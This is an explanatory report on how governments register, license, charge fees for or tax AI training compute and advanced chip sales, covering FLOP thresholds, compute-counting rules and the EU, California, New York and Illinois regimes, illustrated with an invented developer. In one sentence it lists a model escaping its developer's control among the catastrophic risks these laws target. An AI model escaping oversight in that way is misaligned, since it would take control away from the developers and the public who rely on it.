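# Registration and licensing regimes for AI training compute and advanced chip sales

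## Training compute, advanced chips and the four instruments

Registration and licensing regimes for AI training compute are laws that require companies that build the largest AI models, or sell the chips for building them, to identify themselves, ask permission or pay. The United States has required a licence to export the fastest AI chips to China since October 2022. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to notify regulators of their largest models, and several American states have since passed their own laws covering the same few companies. Proposals go much further, and the strictest would require a government permit for each large model before its training begins. Lawmakers have tended to base these duties on how many fast chips a company buys or sells and how much computation it uses to build a model.

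### What a training run is

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. The parameters start out random. To train the model, a computer takes a passage from a huge collection of text, uses the model to predict each next word, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It then repeats this with other passages. The whole process is called a training run, and for the largest models it takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips working in step. Developers call the long main stage pre-training. Shorter rounds follow, using hand-picked examples or rewards for good answers. Running the trained model to answer the public's questions is called inference and is not part of training.

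Adjusting the parameters is plain arithmetic, mostly additions and multiplications. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one such calculation on numbers with a fractional part, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second, which measures the chip's speed. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car travels, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

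Anyone who knows the hardware can work out the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training. If the chips average 40 per cent of that in practice, the run takes 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

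Real training runs have passed that scale. OpenAI's first GPT model took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2018, GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10²⁵ and GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, nearly 10²⁷, according to the estimates in Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, according to Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026). The formula offers a rough check on the GPT-6 Astra figure. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported a run of 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. For a total of 10²⁷ operations, each chip would have to perform about 10¹⁵ per second, which is well within the capacity of Nvidia's current hardware. An inspector with the company's records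 could do the same calculation more accurately.

No one has settled which operations the definition should count toward the total. Estimates usually cover only the final training run, but a good deal of computing happens before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than its predecessor once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. The EU's count is broader and includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Whether a developer crosses a legal threshold can therefore depend on how the rule is worded.

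### Why regulators look to chips and compute

Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for regulating through compute largely on this difference. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can refuse to sell it, refuse to rent it out or disconnect it.

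Chips can also be counted and their speed measured, though more easily by the company that holds the records than by outsiders. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres in the summer of 2026. Chip companies mostly do not disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI has to work from revenue and similar evidence. Training compute is even harder for outsiders to measure. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose true figure it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large would determine whether many models near a threshold counted as above or below it. The argument for regulating chips and compute because they can be counted therefore works only if the law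 gives officials access to company records. Even with that access, Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments have relied on what developers report about themselves under the EU, American and British arrangements.

The third attraction is that very few firms make the chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the hardware behind the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the controlled dual-use goods in nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Two years later, Tom's Hardware's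 *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* still found no other chipmaker with competitive volume at the most advanced level, though China's SMIC was making some 20,000 silicon wafers a month one step behind, most of them reportedly for Huawei. Ansari expects the concentration to weaken and thinks governments have limited time to exploit it.

Governments will also regulate how people use finished models, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that this is enough for the worst dangers. A copy of a trained model runs on fairly little hardware, and once developers post it online or thieves steal it, officials don't know where the copies are. Regulators therefore have reason to act during training, the last stage at which the project is large, expensive and in one place.

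Compute measures danger only loosely. When users set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical agents. Specialised models like this can take little compute to train, so a rule based on compute will catch the most expensive general-purpose models but miss some cheap, narrow ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* therefore treats a compute figure as a filter for deciding which models officials should examine more closely, which seems about right.

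### The run and the sale

A government can regulate the training run, measured in FLOP, by putting a duty on the developer, or it can regulate the chip sale, measured in chip speed and quantity, by putting a duty on the supplier. These duties often fall on different companies, because the companies that train the best-known models mostly do not buy the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. A rule on domestic chip sales would therefore reach OpenAI only through the companies it rents from.

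It would also reach many others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including the chips that serve their users. Some of the rest is used by the in-house laboratories of Google and Meta, and much of it by people who will never train a large model. There are few major buyers, however, and five American companies owned 71 per cent of AI compute at that date, by Epoch AI's count.

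Controls on chip sales reach further abroad than controls on training runs. An American statute on training runs has little hold over a developer in Shenzhen, whereas an export licence applies before the chips leave the country. However, the seller must act months or years before anyone knows what a particular chip will be used for. Rented computing power does not fit neatly under either control, because the customer uses the chips without buying them. Belfield would combine the two controls by letting only developers who accept oversight of their training runs accumulate large stocks of advanced chips.

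### Four instruments, one developer and one seller

Two invented companies, Larkfield and the chip seller Dunmore, illustrate what a law might require at each point. Dunmore sells 20,000 advanced chips a year at $30,000 each, for $600 million in total.

Registration requires you to tell the authority who you are and what you hold or do, but you don't need its approval. Larkfield would file its name, its owners, a contact and its planned compute of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and could switch on its chips the same day. Dunmore would file a list of what it sold and to whom. The authority can punish a false or missing return.

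A licence is permission that a company must obtain before it acts, and the authority can refuse it, attach conditions or later withdraw it. Larkfield would submit its plans and wait for a decision. At $3 per chip per hour, about the rate that Infobae used for GPT-6 Astra, 50,000 idle chips cost $3.6 million a day, so a 30-day review would cost Larkfield $108 million unless it found other work for the chips. Dunmore would apply before shipping to a given buyer and keep the goods in its warehouse until it received an answer. Belfield imagines that a duty to notify the government of large runs could in time become a requirement for advance approval, which regulators already impose on rocket launches. One American proposal from 2024 combined registration and licensing, with pre-registration for smaller models and permits for larger ones.

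A fee is a payment tied to the cost of a government service or of supervising the payer, so it should fall when that cost falls. If the authority spends $20 million a year supervising ten developers of similar size, Larkfield's share is $2 million. If an examiner needs 20 hours for one of Dunmore's applications and an hour costs $100, Dunmore owes $2,000.

A tax is a compulsory payment that raises money for the government in general. The government does not have to show what overseeing the payer costs, and the payer gets no permission in exchange. Larkfield's run uses 120 million chip-hours, worth $360 million at the same $3 rate, so a 5 per cent tax on it would raise $18 million, nine times the fee. A 10 per cent tax on Dunmore's sales would raise $60 million.

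Legislators often combine these. A licence usually brings a register with it, because the authority keeps the applications, and often a fee. Of the main schemes in force in December 2026, two regulate the run and one the sale:

| Scheme | Point of control | Nearest instrument |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Run | Registration: developers notify the European Commission of their largest models |
| US state laws, such as California's | Run | Registration: large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
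| US export controls | Sale | Licence: exporters of advanced chips need permission for certain destinations and users |

### Why the label matters

The US federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the instruments draw on different ones. A register or a licence for training runs would most naturally rest on the commerce power, under which Congress regulates interstate and foreign trade. A tax rests on the taxing power, and Congress can attach a register to a tax, as it did for machine guns in 1934. The EU's AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise the rules of the internal market, which requires only a qualified majority of member states. That power does not extend to taxes, and an EU-wide tax on compute would need the consent of every member state.

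Whether a charge is a fee or a tax also determines who may set the amount. An American agency can set a fee if a statute lets it charge one, because a court can check the amount against the cost of the service. It cannot set a tax on its own authority. Suppose Larkfield's supervisor spends $2 million on its work on the company and bills it $18 million as a fee. Larkfield's lawyers would have a good case that the other $16 million is a tax Congress never voted for. Judges look at how a payment works more than at its name. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court upheld as a tax a payment that the 2010 health-insurance law had called a penalty. The distinction matters more for Dunmore's exports, because the Export Clause of the Constitution forbids taxes on exports even if Congress has voted for them, while a genuine fee for a service to exporters can be upheld.

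Each instrument has a different measure of success. A register succeeds if its list is complete and accurate, even if no developer changes its plans. A licensing scheme can be judged by the dangerous training runs it stops or makes safer, weighed against the harmless runs it delays. A fee succeeds if it covers the authority's costs. A tax meant to raise money works only if Larkfield keeps training, since a rate high enough to make it stop would bring in nothing.

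## Deciding which training runs are covered

A registration or licensing law has to define which training runs it covers. It can base this on the compute used to train a model, the finished model's capabilities, or the developer's revenue or spending on AI research. Compute was the first of these tests to appear in law, and lawmakers mostly use the others to adjust it.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ come from

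Most American measures set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which required developers above the threshold to report to the federal government. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this was the first compute threshold any government adopted. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but state legislators had already used the figure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined it with a minimum training cost of $100 million. SB 53, the California law in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP but imposes its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

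The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say the drafters probably wanted to cover the leading models of the time. One of these was GPT-4, which was trained with about twice the threshold amount. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Above it, a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and its developer has lighter duties than the developer of a model classified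 as posing systemic risk.

Neither number is a known point at which models become dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research singles out models above 10²⁶ FLOP as especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and that most supporters of SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation after GPT-4. Most risks rise gradually rather than jumping at a threshold, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, so any line is a compromise between what lawmakers worry about and what they can measure. The thresholds proposed for international agreements differ by factors of a hundred or more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that name figures. One would regulate training from 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴, which would have ruled out GPT-4. Two others would regulate training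 from 10²⁵ and ban it only above 10²⁷, roughly the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate its training compute from the design of the model or from the hardware. The design method starts from tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a computer splits text. For each token, the forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about four. That gives:

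training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues found that a fuller calculation, which allowed for the length of the training texts, gave a figure only about 6 per cent higher. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the developer should multiply by the number of active parameters only.

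The hardware method uses the formula from the previous section, chips × speed × utilisation × time. A regulator can also work backwards from a threshold to estimate how many chips a run would need to reach it. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ in 90 days therefore takes about 32,000 chips, and reaching the EU's 10²⁵ takes about 3,200. At the $3 per chip-hour used earlier, the larger run costs about $208 million and the smaller one about $21 million.

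The number of chips alone does not determine whether a training run reaches 10²⁶ operations. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of peak speed and that large runs last two to four months. At 60 per cent of peak speed, 16,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in four months, while a two-month run at 20 per cent would need about 96,000 chips.

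The two methods also give different results, by a factor of about 1.4 on average across the 23 models for which Erben and colleagues found enough published detail. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, trains a second model that comes to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by design and 1.12 × 10²⁶ by hardware. Only the hardware estimate is over the American threshold. Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both estimates and take the geometric mean, which here is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The European Commission lets developers choose their method and asks only that the estimate be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30 per cent. A company could report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model that actually used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold, without breaking the rule on estimates. A drafter who wants fewer disputes near the threshold should name one method or say how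 to combine them.

Halving the length of the numbers a chip processes makes them less precise but roughly doubles its operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can nearly double its legal total on the same chips in the same time.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and other hard cases

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues prefer a narrower test: count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. The tests lead to the same answer in many cases, but not in all:

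| Compute spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Synthetic data kept private | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if it could train other models |
| Synthetic data made public | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Several models merged into one | Add them up | Add them up, counting a shared base once |
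| Several models used as parts of a larger one | Add them up | Count only the largest |
| Training a "teacher" model that a smaller one imitates | Leave out | Leave out |

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. If Larkfield generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because Larkfield could not have found the ten without generating the others. If Larkfield publishes the data, none of that compute counts, since developers may be unable to tell the data from other public text. Erben and colleagues would also exclude the compute for reusable private data, though they concede that this fits badly with the AI Act, whose preamble mentions synthetic data generation.

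Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts its parameters according to a reward, raises a similar question on a larger scale, because generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to produce each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so a rule that ignored the generation would have missed over 99 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues count the generation because the positions were useful mainly to the program that produced them. The Commission's rule on private data also suggests counting it, although the rule leaves out the compute used to train any separate model that scores the attempts. The question mattered little for language models when developers used about 99 per cent of their training compute for pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan report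 that by 2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected the share to grow.

The Commission does not count compute from experiments that help a model only through what the staff learned from them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute should count twice when a run crashes and resumes from an earlier saved copy, a case that is not on the Commission's list of exclusions. The answer will seldom affect whether a run is covered. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced efficiency by only about 1 per cent.

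The compute total for a combined model depends heavily on the counting rule. If a developer assembles ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each into a larger one, the Commission's rule gives 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would record 10²⁵, because the assembly mostly pools abilities its parts already had, but they admit that a developer could use their rule to hide compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, can leave even more compute uncounted. Neither rule includes the larger model's training, so a model that owes much of its ability to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be recorded at a small fraction of that. Including it would create another problem, because one large model may teach dozens of small ones and each would inherit the whole total.

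The Commission generally presumes that a company modifying another company's model has made a new model, with duties of its own, if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Officials still judge each case individually, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Outsiders often don't know the original figure, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold for systemic-risk models as a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. SB 1047 would have used a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a covered model. Either rule will miss effective modifications that use little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per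 cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute.

### How good a test compute is

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can apply it before training starts. Nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it exists, but a developer has to reserve thousands of chips and budget for them in advance, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. Engineers for the developer and the regulator can both recalculate that number, which leaves less to argue about than a judgement of how dangerous the model is. The cost of compute keeps most universities and small firms out of the regime without any special exemption. Developers also have less reason to evade the threshold by cutting compute, because doing so usually produces a weaker model.

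Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research which found that improvements in training methods for language models are worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would match one that took 10²⁶ in late 2023, yet fall below both the American and the European thresholds. Erben and colleagues reply that developers have mostly put the savings into still larger models, so the newest abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Their argument holds if the aim is to watch the frontier, but not if the aim is to catch every model that can, say, help someone make a pathogen, because the compute needed to train such a model falls each year.

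The compute used to run a model after training also makes it harder to decide which models to cover. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this compute now contributes about as much to a model's ability as training does. They report that the smaller o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, though Epoch AI judges that o3-mini probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even among the largest models, more compute does not guarantee a better one. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had received, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

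A law could count the compute a model uses to answer users, but for a popular product that total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, so the law would mostly measure popularity. A training threshold is the better test because, as Erben and colleagues observe, long reasoning seems to work only on models that have already had a good deal of pre-training. The threshold would therefore still cover most of the models that benefit from long reasoning. It would miss some small ones, and a scheme that relies on compute needs another way to cover them.

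A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ in its records. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Regulators may face more models than this, since Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned variants once and cannot count unannounced models.

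Each covered model may need an expert assessment, so including older models can leave officials less time for the newest ones. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, aiming to monitor the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

### Revenue, capability and the company as a whole

Revenue is simple to check because large companies already have audited accounts, and a revenue test protects start-ups. Revenue alone would be a poor guide, because a supermarket chain has large revenue but trains no frontier models, while a laboratory funded by investors can train an enormous one before it sells anything. SB 53 uses revenue only to sort developers that have already passed 10²⁶ operations. If Larkfield earned $300 million last year, it would count as a frontier developer because of its compute but would not have the duties reserved for large ones.

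A test based on a model's capabilities would be closest to what lawmakers care about. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts do not agree on which capabilities are dangerous or how to measure them, and that dangerous capabilities are likely to emerge during training, when measurement is hardest. Such a test also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would subject them to regulation.

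The EU uses capability to correct its compute test. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can try to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not count as evidence, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing a risk that remains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Using capability as a correction seems right, since compute decides whom the regulator looks at first, and a developer cannot avoid that scrutiny by declining to run capability tests.

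Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that many risks do not come from a single model: a spy may steal an algorithm, an employee may sabotage safety systems, or a developer may run hundreds of small models together. Under a company test, regulators also would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, which is a major difficulty in the counting rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models.

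Companies could split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and banking regulators have long experience of treating firms under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, whose spending is too low to count. They concede that a company test would not be enough if that happened. Their definition of the research that counts is also more open to dispute than a FLOP total, because it depends partly on whether a developer aims at, or could foresee, abilities comparable to human thought.

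The two approaches combine well. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a law that would cover any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP and regulate the company's activities as a whole. Developers would know in advance whether a run will cross the threshold, and the law would also apply to their smaller models and their security. Larkfield, whose first run took 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $360 million, would be covered by this law but could fall outside a $1 billion spending test.

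### Keeping the threshold up to date

Before choosing how to update the threshold, a drafter has to know whether it should rise or fall, which depends on its purpose. If the law is meant to cover every model with a given ability, more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the law is meant to follow the frontier, the growth of the largest runs and a regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it.

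Legislators can set the compute threshold in the statute and amend it when necessary. Developers then know whether the law covers them, but the threshold becomes outdated between amendments. California's SB 53 reduces this problem slightly. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

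Legislators can instead delegate the decision, as the EU did. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. It has not acted quickly. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to help their own companies, and the Commission planned to brief member states that September, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens more models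 were about to cross the threshold and fines were due to begin in August.

A relative threshold would adjust automatically. Erben and colleagues consider setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold would now be near 10²⁶. However, a company could gain or lose duties because of a rival's announcement, and leading laboratories could choose what to disclose with that in mind. Tying the threshold to a forecast avoids this problem but depends on the forecast being accurate. Training compute at the frontier grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. If the EU had raised its 10²⁵ threshold by 4.5 times a year from late 2023, the threshold would have reached about 9 × 10²⁶ by late 2026, almost the size of GPT-6 Astra, and the law would now cover hardly anyone.

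Erben and colleagues tentatively favour continuous assessment by an expert body, with formal reviews twice a year. They would also have the regulator publish the range in which it expects the threshold to move, so that developers, whose training runs last two to six months, can plan before they commit their chips. This approach relies more on the regulator's competence than a number set in statute does, but officials who can see the companies' own figures are better placed to choose the number than legislators working from public estimates.

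## Setting up a register of developers and training runs

A threshold defines which developers a law covers, but the authority still has to find out who they are, whom to contact at each one and perhaps which training runs they have under way. A register collects this information.

New York opened a register in November 2026. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must sign up by 1 January 2027, when the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025, though she thought it was too vague. The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it close to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed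 in July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

The three state laws impose mostly the same duties. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois or 15 days in California. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute, in one of the ways the laws list, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The listed ways include helping someone make a biological weapon and escaping the developer's control.

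Only New York and Illinois add a register. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties under the California law, none of which is registration. California's officials therefore have to work out for themselves which companies must report to them.

In the EU, developers register models rather than themselves. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of each model that meets the test for systemic risk. A model is presumed to meet it if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can on its own initiative classify the model as posing systemic risk.

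### What became of the federal reporting rule

The United States came close to having a federal register of training runs. Executive Order 14110, which introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Companies would have reported any run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about security, safety tests and who held the model's parameters, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

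The proposal also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100s. Larkfield, with 50,000 H100s, would have had to report its training run but not its cluster. The order ended in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule. The state registers do not replace it, because neither New York's nor Illinois's statutory list of facts requires a company to report its training runs.

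### Four versions of a register

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed academic proposal. Each national government would keep a database of leading models, based on the registers that governments already keep for drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials. Developers would mostly report what they already know, and the proposal includes no licensing requirement or mandatory safety standards.

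| | New York | Illinois | EU | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Same as New York | The developer of each model that meets the test | The developer of each leading model |
| When | Before developing, releasing or operating a model in the state | Same as New York | Within two weeks of meeting the test or knowing that the model will | Before release |
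| Main facts | Names, offices, owners, contacts | Same as New York | Evidence that the model meets the test | Size, compute, data, hardware, security, test results |
| Renewal | Every two years, or on a material change | Every year, or on a material change | No fixed date | Twice a year |
| Penalty for not filing | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of customers, then a fine based on turnover |

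### When to file

New York's duty can apply from the start of training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a company as a frontier developer once it starts a run in which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. However, the Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If Larkfield trained its first model in Texas and nobody in New York worked on it, Larkfield could wait to comply until it offered the model to New Yorkers, possibly months after the run ended. If it had an engineering team in Manhattan, the duty would probably apply sooner.

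The Illinois definition covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model but does not mention intention. Larkfield's run passes 10²⁶ operations on about its 59th day, and its lawyers could argue that Larkfield had no frontier model until then. The argument is weak because the definition also covers anyone who initiates training, but New York's wording avoids the argument altogether.

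The EU's law has the earliest notification deadline of those in force. Larkfield will have estimated its compute before the main run, and it plans to use seventeen times the EU's threshold. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, it should notify the Commission within two weeks of settling its plans.

McKernon and colleagues would let developers wait until just before release to register. By then a developer knows the model's final size and safety test results, so it can file a more complete form, but officials can't ask questions during training. It seems best to require two filings, a short one stating the planned compute before the run and a full one before release. The BIS proposal came close to this, with its six-month notice and follow-up questions.

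### Larkfield's filing, field by field

Suppose Larkfield is about to start the 100-day run described earlier. It earned $800 million last year, so it is above the revenue line. It is privately owned, with its head office in Austin and some of its engineers in Manhattan. The table gives its answers under New York's law, the EU's and the registry proposal:

| Field | Larkfield's entry | Where it has to give it |
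|---|---|---|
| Names | Larkfield Inc., trading as Larkfield | New York, registry proposal |
| Offices | Austin (head office), Manhattan | New York |
| Owners of 5 per cent or more | Founder 31 per cent, two venture funds 18 and 12 per cent, a cloud company 7 per cent | New York |
| Former owners of 5 per cent or more, past five years | A fund that sold its 6 per cent stake in 2024 | New York |
| Contacts | General counsel, head of security, head of policy | New York |
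| Training compute | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, estimated from hardware | EU, registry proposal |
| Hardware | 50,000 rented H100s for 100 days | Registry proposal |
| Model size | 1 trillion parameters, all active | Registry proposal |
| Training data | 28 trillion tokens of web text, code and licensed books | Registry proposal |
| Security and test results | Summary of access controls, results of weapons and hacking tests | Registry proposal |

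The New York entries fit on a page or two, and the company's lawyers could complete them without consulting an engineer. An official could learn from them whom to contact, but not that Larkfield was about to train a model. However, the Act lets the state's new AI office, DIGIT, prescribe the form and require further information. DIGIT could therefore ask for planned compute and a start date without new legislation, though a developer might dispute how far that power goes.

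The technical fields are useful partly because officials can check them against each other. The design formula from the previous section gives 6 × 1 trillion parameters × 28 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the hardware estimate. If Larkfield had reported a model half that size, the formula would have given 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold and half the hardware estimate. Estimates by the two methods commonly differ by a factor of about 1.4, so a factor of two would justify calling Larkfield to ask about the difference.

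The ownership rule requires a private company to name everyone who holds 5 per cent or more, but a publicly traded company only has to name holders of 50 per cent or more. If Larkfield went public and its founder kept a 31 per cent stake, its list of current owners would be empty. A legislature that wants to know whether a foreign government is buying into an AI developer should probably use the 5 per cent threshold for both.

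### Paying for the register

The Act's section on registration, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from working on a frontier model in the state unless it has filed and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, divides that cost into "pro rata shares", but the legislature did not specify what the shares should be proportional to.

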